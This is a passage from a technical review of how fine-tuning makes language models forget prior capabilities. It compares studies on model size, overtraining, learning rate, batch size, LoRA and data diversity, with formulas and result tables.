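Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) tried to predict forgetting from model size in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five models (41 million, 109 million, 334 million, 665 million and 1.27 billion parameters) on roughly 100 tokens of web text per parameter. They then fine-tuned each on twelve domains from the Pile, including scientific papers, emails, computer code and parliamentary proceedings.

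For each domain they used five amounts of text, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and mixed in five proportions of pretraining text, from none to 5%, for a total of 1,500 runs across the study. In each run they picked the point where the model best predicted held-out text from the target domain, and measured how much its loss on pretraining text had risen by then.

They fitted this equation to the results:

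$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}} = \mathcal{L}^{0}_{\text{pt}} + A\,\frac{D_{\text{ft}}^{\,\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

The left-hand side is the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning, and the first term on the right is the same loss before fine-tuning. N is the number of weights, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and p is the proportion of pretraining text in the mix. The other letters are constants that Bethune and colleagues fitted separately for each domain. The β here is not the weight of a KL penalty. Since N is in the denominator, the formula predicts less forgetting in larger models. More fine-tuning text leads to more forgetting because the model trains longer before reaching its best point.

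For the scientific papers, α is 0.74, β is 0.30, A is 1,523, B is 544 and E is 0.06. With 3 million tokens of papers, D to the power β is about 88. For the model with 109 million weights, N to the power α is about 887,000. The middle term is 1,523 × 88 / 887,000, or about 0.15 nats, and adding E gives a predicted rise of 0.21 nats. For the model with 1.27 billion weights, the middle term falls to 0.02 nats and the predicted rise is 0.08 nats.

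If 1% of the mix is old text, 1 + Bp becomes 6.44. In the formula, this has the same effect as increasing the model with 109 million weights to about 700 million, and its predicted rise in loss falls from 0.21 to 0.10 nats. The largest model's predicted rise falls only from 0.08 to 0.07 nats because it was already small.

The constants vary a lot between domains. These predictions all assume 3 million fine-tuning tokens, and they are approximate because the published constants are rounded:

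| Domain | α | β | A | B | E | Rise at 109 million weights | Same, with 1% old text | Rise at 1.27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.74 | 0.44 | 389 | 9,135 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Scientific papers | 0.74 | 0.30 | 1,523 | 544 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GitHub code | 0.61 | 0.33 | 85 | 1,512 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.53 | 0.10 | 239 | 287 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

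The mathematics problems are the least similar to web text and cause the most forgetting in the small model, while Wikipedia is much closer and causes little. α ranges from 0.32 to 0.81 across the twelve domains, so making the model ten times larger shrinks the middle term by a factor of about 2 to 6.5.

E stays close to 0.05 or 0.06 everywhere, and neither a larger model nor more pretraining text reduces it. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ended with a very low rate, which lets a model reach a slightly better solution, and fine-tuning at a higher constant rate undoes some of that improvement. Further training on only pretraining text at that rate would have the same effect. In the largest model, E accounts for most of the predicted rise for scientific papers, so most of that rise doesn't come from training on the papers themselves.

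Bethune and colleagues interpret the formula in terms of capacity. In their account, a small model has to divide its weights between the old text and the new, and B reflects how efficiently the model uses the weights assigned to the old text. The fit doesn't test that account, because the models differed in more than size. The fine-tuning learning rate was a thirtieth of the highest rate used in pretraining, which was 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0003 for the two larger ones. The larger models therefore got gentler fine-tuning. They were also pretrained on more text, since the number of tokens per parameter was about the same for all the models.

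The formula's average error is 0.49% of the whole loss, or about 0.015 nats when the loss is 3 nats. That is small compared with the middle term's 0.15 nats for the model with 109 million weights, but it is more than half of the term's 0.02 nats for the largest model. The formula is therefore more reliable for showing that small models forget a lot than for estimating how much large ones forget.

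When Bethune and colleagues converted the forgetting in these experiments into wasted pretraining, the larger models did worse. The smaller models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress, and the larger ones lost much less. But pretraining a large model takes so much more computing time that its smaller loss still wasted more of it.

### Filling a model up

Marek and colleagues varied how much of their models' capacity the training data took up. They pretrained a model with only 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of mixed English and Spanish, or about 17,000 tokens per parameter. The model couldn't reach a low loss on both languages, whatever the mix. More Spanish in the data made it better at Spanish and worse at English.

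They then fine-tuned two models of this size on Spanish with a KL penalty. The model pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the strength of the penalty set the tradeoff between the two.

In a larger set of runs, each model was fine-tuned until it reached a fixed loss on Spanish, or for 100 epochs if it never did. Among models of the same size, those with longer pretraining forgot more. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. Every model reached the target with a weak penalty, but forgot a great deal. When the penalty was strong, models that were small or had trained for a very long time never reached the target.

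That last result is what we would expect if the model lacked the capacity to do both, rather than if it had just been trained badly. Missing the target after 100 epochs makes a lack of capacity more plausible, though it doesn't prove that no set of weights could do both.

The comparison between sizes is less clear. A small model must train on more text than a large one to reach the same loss, so the small models in this comparison also received more pretraining per parameter. They may have forgotten more because their limited capacity was already used up, or because long pretraining does harm in some other way.

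Marek and colleagues repeated the test with general web text for pretraining and mathematical web pages for fine-tuning. Larger models again forgot less at the same pretraining loss, but replaying old text with a KL penalty made a bigger difference than size. Most of the models had no more than 46 million weights. The researchers estimated capacity from size and pretraining loss and did not measure how much information the models held.

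### Full, or fragile?

Long pretraining can also harm models of a more practical size. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after SFT on a set of assistant conversations, the 3-trillion-token copy did worse than the 2.3-trillion-token copy, by up to 3% on a test of instruction following and about 2% on general benchmarks. It performed at the level of copies pretrained on half as much text.

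Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. Badly chosen learning rates don't easily explain it, since the researchers used the rate that gave each copy its best score on the target task. The decline began after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter. If the decline depends on this ratio, the larger model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the same level. Springer and colleagues leave open whether it would decline then.

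A model with no spare capacity would behave this way, but they propose that longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to any change. To test this, they pretrained models with 15 million to 90 million weights on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. They then added random noise to the weights and measured how much worse the models became at predicting web text. The same amount of noise did more damage to models pretrained on more tokens.

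Noise adds no new knowledge to a model, so the damage is hard to explain as new knowledge overwriting old. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

They also worked out why this should happen in a very simple network, which multiplies its input by two matrices in turn and learns to imitate a fixed matrix. Such a network learns the features of that matrix one at a time, strongest first. Let σ with the subscript n be the strength of the nth feature, d the width of the matrices, and γ the size of the noise added to each weight. Learning one more feature changes the loss after noise by at least

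$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss without noise by σ², but it also gives the network larger weights for the noise to disturb, which adds 2dγ²σ to the loss. With d at 100 and γ at 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 then lowers the loss after noise by 3. Learning one of strength 0.3 lowers the loss without noise by 0.09, but the noise adds 0.15, so the loss after noise rises by 0.06. Every later feature is weaker still, so learning it also raises the loss after noise, even though it would lower the loss without noise.

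*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* traces the fragility to the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of pretraining. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, a step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step lands further from the bottom than it started. A rate of 0.1 therefore keeps training out of any region with a curvature above 20, while a rate of 0.01 raises the limit to 200. Lowering the rate lets the model settle in a more sharply curved region, where a later step of ordinary size does more damage.

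Real language models are trained with more complicated methods than this, so the paper tests the idea on two of them. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 billion, both used a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and a falling one near the end. In both, the estimated curvature stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the model were running out of capacity, forgetting should have increased more gradually as it trained on more text. The paper calls this evidence correlational and doesn't claim to prove the cause.

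Falling learning rates can't be the whole explanation either. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero at the end of each of their small pretraining runs, and the longer runs still produced more fragile models. Ramasesh and colleagues found no case where longer pretraining made their image networks forget more, but they measured forgetting of a fine-tuned task, not of pretraining.

Another result from Marek and colleagues is evidence that capacity alone doesn't explain forgetting. They pretrained models with 6 million weights to the same English loss at different learning rates, then fine-tuned them to the same Spanish loss. The models pretrained at a high rate forgot less. If size and pretraining loss determined how much room was left, these models should have forgotten about the same amount.

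Starting fine-tuning from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate fell might help if a model is fragile, but it won't add capacity to a model that is already full. A model could be both full and fragile, because packing more information into the same weights may require each weight to be more exact.

### Larger models that forgot as much or more

Most of these experiments use far smaller models than those companies adapt for their own use. Thede and colleagues took seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families that could already follow instructions, with 4 billion to 80 billion weights, and trained each on the same legal or medical data with the same settings. Using their CapTrack tests, they found no consistent relation between model size and forgetting.

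The model family often mattered more than model size. After SFT on the legal data, answers became 39.3% less verbose in the Gemma models and 35.8% less verbose in the Llama models, but only 3.4% less verbose in the Qwen models. Robustness in other languages fell by as much as 29.4% in the Llama models, with no clear relation to size.

Despite the lack of a "consistent trend", size did seem to matter for some abilities, and where Thede and colleagues describe a pattern, it favours the larger models. Small and medium models had the worst losses in mathematics, in keeping to a required output format and in attempting tasks with incomplete instructions. Smaller models also lost more of their ability to cite the right source.

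The design would make a modest overall trend hard to see. Thede and colleagues sort seven models into three size groups and three families. Seven models can't cover all nine combinations, so differences between families interfere with the comparison between sizes. The 80-billion-weight Qwen model is also a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token, so it's unclear whether it should count as larger than a 70-billion-weight Llama model that uses all of them.

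*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the December 2025 study in which forgetting seemed to get worse with size, trained instruction-tuned Qwen models on five tasks that followed those of Luo and colleagues. It used LoRA, which trained fewer than 0.5% as many parameters as the model had, but LoRA's update can still change every entry of the original weight matrices. The result needs the same check as the BLOOMZ scores, since larger models usually start with higher scores and can lose more.

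### What the comparisons held fixed

Much of the disagreement follows from what each study kept equal when it changed the size of the model:

| Study | Kept equal across sizes | Did larger models forget less? |
|---|---|---|
| Ramasesh and colleagues | Pretraining data, and accuracy on the new task | Yes |
| Bethune and colleagues | Tokens per parameter, and stopping at each model's best target loss | Yes |
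| Marek and colleagues | Pretraining loss, and final loss on the target task | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues | Fine-tuning data and learning rate | No, but the trend in BLOOMZ disappears or reverses after correction for guessing |
| Thede and colleagues | Fine-tuning data and all training settings | Not consistently |

The first three studies took performance on the target task into account when comparing models, and in all three the larger models forgot less. The other two used the same training recipe for every model size, which may train some models harder than necessary. Larger models often need a lower learning rate, as in the pretraining runs of Bethune and colleagues, so a rate that suits a small model may be too high for a large one. A large model may also learn the target task well before the recipe ends, after which the remaining steps can damage its other capabilities without teaching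 it much.

The choice of measure may matter just as much. Two of the three studies that found larger models retain more relied mainly on loss on old text, while the two that did not find this used benchmarks. Comparing points lost on a benchmark can mislead when models start from different scores, as Harmon and colleagues' Qwen2.5 coding models did. The studies that found a benefit from size also used much smaller models, apart from one preliminary experiment by Ramasesh and colleagues.

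A better test would use several sizes from one family with the same number of tokens per parameter, tune the learning rate separately for each, and stop every run at the same gain on the target task. It would then measure the share of questions that each model answered correctly before fine-tuning but not after. None of these studies did all of that. Until one does, a developer choosing between two existing models should consider how each was pretrained as well as its size, since a small model may have been trained on 3,000 tokens per parameter and a large one on 400.

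## Training intensity: learning rate, number of steps and trained parameters

A developer who fine-tunes an existing model can control the intensity of that training, but not the pretraining. Intensity can refer to at least five settings: the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs, amount of data and number of weights trained.

The learning rate sets the size of each step. The batch size is the number of examples the training program averages over before it takes a step, so a larger batch gives a steadier direction. Together with the amount of data and the number of epochs, the batch size fixes the number of steps:

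$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{examples} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}}$$

Raising the batch size without changing the number of epochs reduces the number of training steps. The tool-use dataset of Joshi and colleagues contains 4,046 examples, so two epochs take about 506 steps with a batch size of 16 but only about 126 with a batch size of 64.

Developers usually fine-tune with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Each step then changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so the learning rate times the number of steps is a rough upper limit on the weight's total change. Most weights end up closer to their starting values than this limit allows, because steps in opposite directions cancel. Training fewer weights limits the directions in which the model can move, but not how far it can move in them.

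Fine-tuning learning rates are so small that they are easier to give in millionths. A rate of 10 millionths is written as 1e-5 in a training script. The figure normally refers to the peak rate, since most runs raise the rate from zero over about the first tenth of the steps and then gradually lower it.

### A law from 2024

Kalajdzievski made an early attempt to put training intensity into a formula. He fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA at six ranks (the width of the thin matrices) from 8 to 256, each for 260 steps of 32 examples. One series of runs used OpenOrca, and the other used the text of 100 news articles from September 2023, after the model's pretraining. He measured forgetting on Wikipedia text as the fine-tuned model's loss against the starting model's predictions.

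Forgetting rose almost in a straight line as the loss on the new data fell:

$$\mathcal{L}_{f} = -c\,\mathcal{L}_{ft} + s$$

The left-hand side is forgetting, and the loss on the right is the fine-tuning loss. The constant c was about 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for the news articles, so an improvement of 0.1 nats on the new data came with about 0.17 nats of forgetting for OpenOrca and 0.11 for the news. The line explained 94.5% of the variation in forgetting for OpenOrca and 97.4% for the news.

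He also fitted forgetting to the number of trained parameters, P, and the number of steps, N. With some of his constants merged, the formula is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{f}(P,N) = C - K\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

This is a shifted power law. The bracket shrinks as P or N grows, so forgetting rises towards the ceiling C, quickly at first and then more slowly. On OpenOrca, α was about 0.035 and β about 0.147, so doubling the steps shrinks the step term by about 10%, while doubling the trained parameters shrinks the parameter term by only about 2%. Doubling the steps therefore adds more forgetting than doubling the parameters, unless the parameter term is more than about four times as large as the step term.

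Kalajdzievski concluded that a developer who wants a given loss on the new data has to accept the forgetting that comes with it. Early stopping (ending a run before the model starts to overfit) and training fewer parameters would not avoid this, because both only move the model to a different point on the same line relating loss to forgetting. His safety test also suggested that low ranks offer little protection. The starting model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests. The rank-8 model, which forgot least by his measure, refused only 24 after training on news and 16 after training on OpenOrca.

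His main experiments varied the rank and the number of steps, but not the learning rate or the batch size, so they could show that stopping earlier moves a model along the line, but not whether a different learning rate would give a better line. When he tested the line on very different numbers of parameters and on other fine-tuning methods, it tended to underestimate forgetting.

### Lower learning rates

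Later work changed the setting that Kalajdzievski had left alone. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, trained small instruction-tuned models on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 medical calculations based on patient notes. They ran up to 20 epochs with a batch size of 16, kept the checkpoint with the best MedCalc score, and then tested it on instruction following, school maths and coding. (For Gemma they left out coding, where the starting model was already weak.) The table shows what happened when they raised the learning rate from 1 to 5 millionths:

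| Model | MedCalc accuracy, 1 → 5 millionths | General score, 1 → 5 millionths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5% → 54.6% | 62.0% → 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% → 57.8% | 78.4% → 54.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9% → 55.1% | 67.3% → 26.6% |
| Average | 53.4% → 55.8% | 69.2% → 38.1% |

The higher rate raised scores on the target task by about 2 points and lowered them elsewhere by about 31. Five millionths is not an extreme rate. Lin and colleagues point out that many of the studies that reported severe forgetting used 5 or 20 millionths. The higher rate lowered scores less on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, and Joshi and colleagues later found a similar pattern.

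The low learning rate worked partly because the runs were long. Gemma3-4B, trained at 1e-6, reached its best MedCalc score at around the twelfth epoch, after about 7,600 steps. A rate can also be too low. When Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 395,000 maths examples, 5e-6 gave the best balance between learning and forgetting, while 5e-7 held back learning. Some of their runs showed noticeable forgetting even at a low rate.

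They offer a theoretical reason why smaller steps should help. Let Δ be a fixed improvement on the new data, and let λ, between 0 and 1, be roughly how far one step moves the model's predictions towards that data. Under their assumptions, the rise in loss on old data is at most

$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where the two constants depend on the model and the data. A lower learning rate shrinks λ and with it the second term. The first term stays, however small the steps are. This is only an upper limit, so it shows that small steps give a better guarantee, not that large steps must do harm.

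The theory also links the safe step size to "hard" tokens, those to which the model assigns very low probability. In the MedCalc answers, most tokens were easy for the models, but a few were hard, such as the number in a clinical conversion factor. If s is the average number of hard tokens per example, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s. The largest safe step for a dataset averaging 16 hard tokens per example would therefore be a quarter of that for a dataset averaging one. This fits a result from the paper's second dataset, in which models judge how well a product matches a shopping query. When the training answers contained only a label and no reasoning, a learning rate of 5 millionths did about as well as 1 millionth.

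Lin and colleagues used this idea to design a modified loss that gives hard tokens less weight. At a learning rate of 5e-6, it raised the average general score from 38.1% to 50.2%, while the MedCalc score fell from 55.8% to 54.2%. Ordinary SFT at 1e-6 had a much higher general score, 69.2%, and its MedCalc score was less than one point below that of the modified loss.

### Sweeps over learning rate, batch size and epochs

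Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for two epochs on chemistry questions, tool use or questions from the American bar exam. They tested seven learning rates from 5×10⁻⁶ to 1×10⁻⁴, each with batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64.

The clearest comparison is on tool use. A run with a learning rate of 5e-5 and a batch size of 64 scored 67.35%, and one with a learning rate of 1e-5 and a batch size of 16 scored 66.32%. The test has 97 questions, so the two runs differed by a single question. A developer who looked only at this score would have picked the higher-rate run, but that run lost much more of the model's prior capabilities. The starting model averaged 64.97% on six benchmarks of those capabilities, the lower-rate run 63.54% and the higher-rate run 54.26%.

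Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives about 0.0063 for the harder run and 0.0051 for the gentler one. The weights could therefore have moved almost as far in the gentler run, yet it did far less damage. The size of each step seems to matter more here than the total, although the difference in batch size may also have contributed.

Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign of catastrophic forgetting that a developer could check during training. They tracked the loss on the new task and several measures of how far the weights had moved. None of these looked noticeably different in the runs where catastrophic forgetting occurred.

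They also repeated the SFT runs from an earlier comparison with RL, in which SFT had forgotten a great deal, and then tried lower rates and smaller batches. The harder runs in this table used 50 or 100 millionths with a batch size of 128. The gentler ones used 5 to 20 millionths with a batch size of 16 or 32. All figures are changes in percentage points:

| Model and target task | Gentler run: target task | Gentler run: prior capabilities | Harder run: target task | Harder run: prior capabilities |
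|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +12.1 | +0.6 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +18.2 | −1.6 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +6.2 | −2.7 | +4.3 | −24.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +24.6 | −3.9 | +26.3 | −20.8 |

On MMLU, the more intensive runs learned less and forgot far more. On IFEval, they scored 2 to 4 points higher on the target task but 17 to 24 points lower elsewhere.

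The tradeoff was worse on the bar exam, where the best compromise gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 points of prior capability. Keeping the average capability loss below 3 points limited the gain to 7.3 points. The dataset has 1,501 examples, so two epochs with a batch size of 16 amount to 188 steps. That may have been too few for the model to learn at low learning rates.

Batch size mattered less than the learning rate. Below the rate at which capability losses became catastrophic, models trained with a batch size of 16 generally learned the target task about as well as those trained with larger batches, or better, with no extra forgetting. Joshi and colleagues attributed this to the additional training steps. At higher rates, the effect of batch size varied between tasks.

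Changing the number of epochs did not solve the problem. Catastrophic forgetting began early in the run, so stopping early would not have prevented it, which supports Kalajdzievski on this point. The early forgetting is also consistent with the learning rate being the cause, because the rate peaked soon after the first tenth of the steps. Adding a third epoch at a low rate improved results on the target task only slightly, and they remained worse than those from two epochs at a higher rate.

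Without a warning sign, developers have to test prior capabilities directly, which takes a lot of compute for 21 settings. Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest batch size and repeatedly halving the range of learning rates, going lower whenever prior capabilities have fallen by more than 2 points. On their own results, this search took four runs per task. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, but its setting for the bar exam was 2.7 points below the best on the sum of target gain and retention.

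### The price of a low rate

Lin's and Joshi's results don't directly contradict Kalajdzievski's line, because Lin and Joshi compared runs by accuracy and he compared them by loss. Two models can have the same accuracy even if one fits the training answers much more closely. A model trained at a high learning rate might have forgotten more only because it reached a lower loss.

Marek and colleagues fine-tuned English models with 6 million weights on Spanish, all to the same loss, and found that the models fine-tuned at lower learning rates forgot less English. In models this small, then, the learning rate affects forgetting even when the fine-tuning loss is the same.

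Training at lower learning rates took more steps, however. Once the rate was low enough, the number of steps needed to reach the target loss was inversely proportional to it. A run that needs 1,000 steps at a rate of 50 millionths would need about 5,000 steps, and five times the computation, at 10 millionths.

This is because each step goes in a straight line, in the direction that looks best from the model's current position. Large steps can overshoot when the best direction changes along the way, while smaller steps follow a smooth curve more closely. Once the steps are small enough, halving them only doubles the number needed to cover the same curve, and the model ends up in the same place. Marek and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate had diminishing returns, with no further benefit for retention once the rate was very low. The upper limit that Lin and colleagues derived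 also levels off as the steps shrink, since its first term doesn't depend on the step size.

This rule also suggests that Joshi's test of longer training was too short. Going from two epochs to three gives a model 1.5 times as many steps, but a model trained at a fifth of the rate would need about five times as many, or ten epochs. The test shows that one extra epoch is too little, not that longer training at a low rate fails. Lin and colleagues allowed up to 20 epochs, and their models nearly caught up.

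### When a lower rate left larger losses

The opposite result comes from training on long reasoning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, took Qwen3-14B-Base, a raw pretrained model, and trained it on 20,480 maths problems. Another model had written the answers, each with a long chain of reasoning. In their main run, they trained for eight epochs (640 steps) at a peak rate of 50 millionths. They also trained for a single epoch of 80 steps at 50 and at 10 millionths. This table gives scores in per cent on competition maths and on four tests of other abilities:

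| Test | Starting model | Main run, step 20 | Main run, step 40 | Main run, step 640 | One epoch at 50 millionths | One epoch at 10 millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 14.7 | 24.3 | 39.1 | 66.0 | 44.3 | 28.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 15.5 | 38.6 | 54.5 | 42.2 | 34.4 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 61.8 | 40.8 | 69.5 | 74.2 | 69.3 | 58.6 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 64.2 | 35.6 | 45.4 | 68.4 | 54.3 | 40.5 |
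| Helpful answers (TruthfulQA) | 94.4 | 49.8 | 77.9 | 96.0 | 79.3 | 61.6 |

After one epoch, the model trained at the lower rate had learned less maths and lost more on every other test. A second epoch at a learning rate of 1e-5 brought coding and knowledge scores back above their starting levels, but the IFEval score recovered only to 41.6%.

In the main run, scores outside maths collapsed by step 20 and then recovered, and all of those in the table ended higher than they started. Over the same period, the average MMLU-Pro answer grew from about 900 tokens to 27,300 by step 20, close to the limit of 32,768, and then shrank to 4,100. At step 20, the model had learned to reason at length but could not yet bring its reasoning to a conclusion. Many responses probably hit the token limit before giving a final answer, which counts as a failure whatever the model knows.

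The rule from Marek and colleagues suggests that the low-rate run ended about where the main run was at step 32, because its learning rate, summed over all steps including warm-up and decay, is about the same as the main run's total up to that point. On eight of the nine benchmarks that Ren and colleagues report, its scores do lie between those of the main run at steps 20 and 40. The lower rate apparently changed the model in much the same way, and training ended while its scores were still recovering from the dip.

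A lower learning rate can therefore leave larger losses when prior capabilities fall and then recover, if training ends before they recover. This is most likely when the training answers look very different from what the model would write. The experiments by Lin and Joshi started from models that could already follow instructions, and used much shorter answers. Ren also compared models that had not learned equally, since the one trained at a rate of 10 millionths was far behind in maths. Ren's result is a reason not to lower the rate without adding steps.

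Longer training does not always restore what was lost. Granite-4.1-8B, another raw pretrained model, fell from 55.2% to 26.5% on IFEval by step 20 and had recovered only to 42.3% by step 640. Ren and colleagues also found that their models became less safe as reasoning improved.

Training too intensely can still reduce a model's capabilities. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 16 epochs with a learning rate of 5e-5 that gradually decayed, its scores held steady or kept improving. When they held the rate constant at 5e-5, some abilities outside maths declined late in the run. At a constant 1e-4, scores fell broadly, including in maths, and the answers grew longer again.

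Another experiment kept the learning rate, batch size and number of steps the same and changed only how often the model saw each example. Eight passes through about 2,560 examples gave 61.7% on competition maths and 63.4% on IFEval, while one pass through 20,480 examples gave 48.0% and 59.8%. The learning rate times the number of steps is therefore only a rough guide to how far training has progressed, even within a single task.

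### LoRA

LoRA can make large changes to a model's full weight matrices even though it trains few parameters, so it may not protect prior capabilities as well as many developers expect. The size of these changes depends partly on γ, a scaling factor by which LoRA multiplies the product of its two thin matrices.

The scaling factor γ makes it hard to compare ranks. Developers commonly set it to a constant divided by the rank, which makes γ 32 times smaller at rank 256 than at rank 8. A high-rank run may then appear to forget little simply because it is learning slowly. To avoid this, Kalajdzievski divided by the square root of the rank, which reduces the difference to a factor of about 5.7. With that correction, higher-rank runs both learned more and forgot more.

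*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, on code and mathematics. LoRA generally learned less of the new material but kept more of the model's other abilities.

Marek and colleagues instead found that LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. It also learned less. They pretrained a model with 205 million weights on general web text, then fine-tuned it for several epochs on 10 million tokens of mathematical web pages, stopping when the loss on held-out text began to rise. However, they used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, and developers usually give LoRA a higher rate than full fine-tuning because its small matrices otherwise learn slowly. They also tested only one small model and ran each method once.

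The MedCalc experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest how both descriptions could be true. They ran LoRA at the same two rates as full fine-tuning, with these results for the two Qwen models:

| Run | Qwen2.5-3B: MedCalc | Qwen2.5-3B: general | Qwen3-4B: MedCalc | Qwen3-4B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 5 millionths | 17.3% | 56.7% | 23.7% | 75.7% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5 millionths | 54.6% | 33.4% | 57.8% | 54.3% |
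| Full fine-tuning, 1 millionth | 49.5% | 62.0% | 54.8% | 78.4% |

LoRA's apparent advantage over full fine-tuning depends on how carefully researchers choose the learning rate for full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 5e-6. When Marek and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning at 1e-6, LoRA learned less and also forgot more.

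The Gemma results are harder to interpret. LoRA's general score was 12.41% at both learning rates, though its MedCalc score differed by 16 points. An identical score from two different models looks more like a problem with the outputs or the grading than ordinary forgetting.

These figures don't show which method is better, because LoRA had learned so little of the target task. At a higher learning rate it might have caught up on MedCalc, and its general score could then have ended up above or below that of full fine-tuning. A fair test would tune the learning rate separately for each method, train both to the same target score, and then compare the models' prior capabilities.

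Models can still lose capabilities severely when fine-tuned with LoRA or similar methods. *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds* (2025) reports that Llama 3.2 1B fell from 33.5% to 3.7% on school maths problems after parameter-efficient fine-tuning, while its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, stayed at about 45%. This result compares the fine-tuned model with the starting model, so it doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would have done worse.

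*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* fine-tuned five models on school maths with and without LoRA, at learning rates of 1e-6, 6e-6 and 6e-5, but it pools the runs and doesn't separate the effect of LoRA from that of the learning rate. Joshi and colleagues left LoRA out of their sweeps and list it as a question for future work. For now, saving memory is a better reason to choose LoRA than protecting prior capabilities.

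## Dataset diversity and the mixing-in of old data

A low learning rate requires more training steps, so many developers try to protect prior capabilities by changing the data instead. The usual advice is to make the data diverse, which can mean three things. Developers can vary the fine-tuning set itself, for instance by adding contracts and client letters to a set of court judgments. They can start from a model whose earlier training was varied. Or they can use replay, which means mixing in data the model has already been trained on, or text that imitates it.

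The fine-tuning loss depends only on the examples in the training set. If they are all about chemistry, an update that improves the model's chemistry but ruins its French still lowers the loss, so nothing in the training corrects it. With some French examples in the set, the same update would raise the loss on them, and training would counteract the damage. A varied dataset should therefore protect the abilities its examples exercise. Replay, which mixes in old data, works in the same way but uses examples meant to exercise what the starting model could already do.

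Variety in earlier training can't work like this, because the earlier examples are absent during fine-tuning and can't counteract its changes to the model. It might still help if the earlier training covered the format or subject of the new data, since fine-tuning then has less to change.

Varied data could also harm the model's existing capabilities. Unless the model already predicts the extra examples well, learning them changes its weights too.

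### Variety within the fine-tuning set

Very few experiments come close to isolating the effect of dataset diversity. To isolate it, an experiment would vary the number of tasks, domains or languages while holding the number of examples and steps fixed, and then test abilities that none of the data cover.

The closest comparison is by Thede and colleagues, who trained three mid-sized models on legal data and, separately, on an equally large sample of Tülu 3's general-purpose data, with identical settings. If narrow data cause forgetting, the general data should have caused less, but the results on their CapTrack tests were mixed. The models trained on general data lost slightly more in maths and reasoning and became worse at refusing unsafe requests, but they handled rephrased questions better and followed required output formats more closely.

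The two datasets differed less than it may seem, because half of the legal set's 60,000 SFT examples were general. Thede and colleagues therefore also removed the general half and trained on legal data alone, with the same overall training budget. This too helped some capabilities and hurt others. Including the general examples often worsened default behaviour and instruction following, where one might expect ordinary chat data to help most.

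Ren and colleagues also kept the number of steps fixed when they repeated a small set of maths problems, and the model trained on fewer distinct problems followed instructions better. But all the examples were maths problems, so this doesn't test a wider range of subjects.

Other studies increased variety and the amount of training together. In *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation*, Stap and Monz (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter translation model on 10, 30, 132 or 272 translation directions (German to English and English to German count as two). The two smaller sets covered only German, English, Korean, Dutch, Russian and Chinese. They also tested translation among six languages outside these two sets, including Czech, Japanese and Swedish. In these tests, the model answered in the wrong language 65% of the time before fine-tuning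 and 31% of the time after fine-tuning on 30 directions.

Most surprisingly, a model trained on 132 translation directions translated between the original six languages slightly better than one trained on just 10 directions among them, scoring 0.880 versus 0.876 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 272 directions, the score fell by 0.003.

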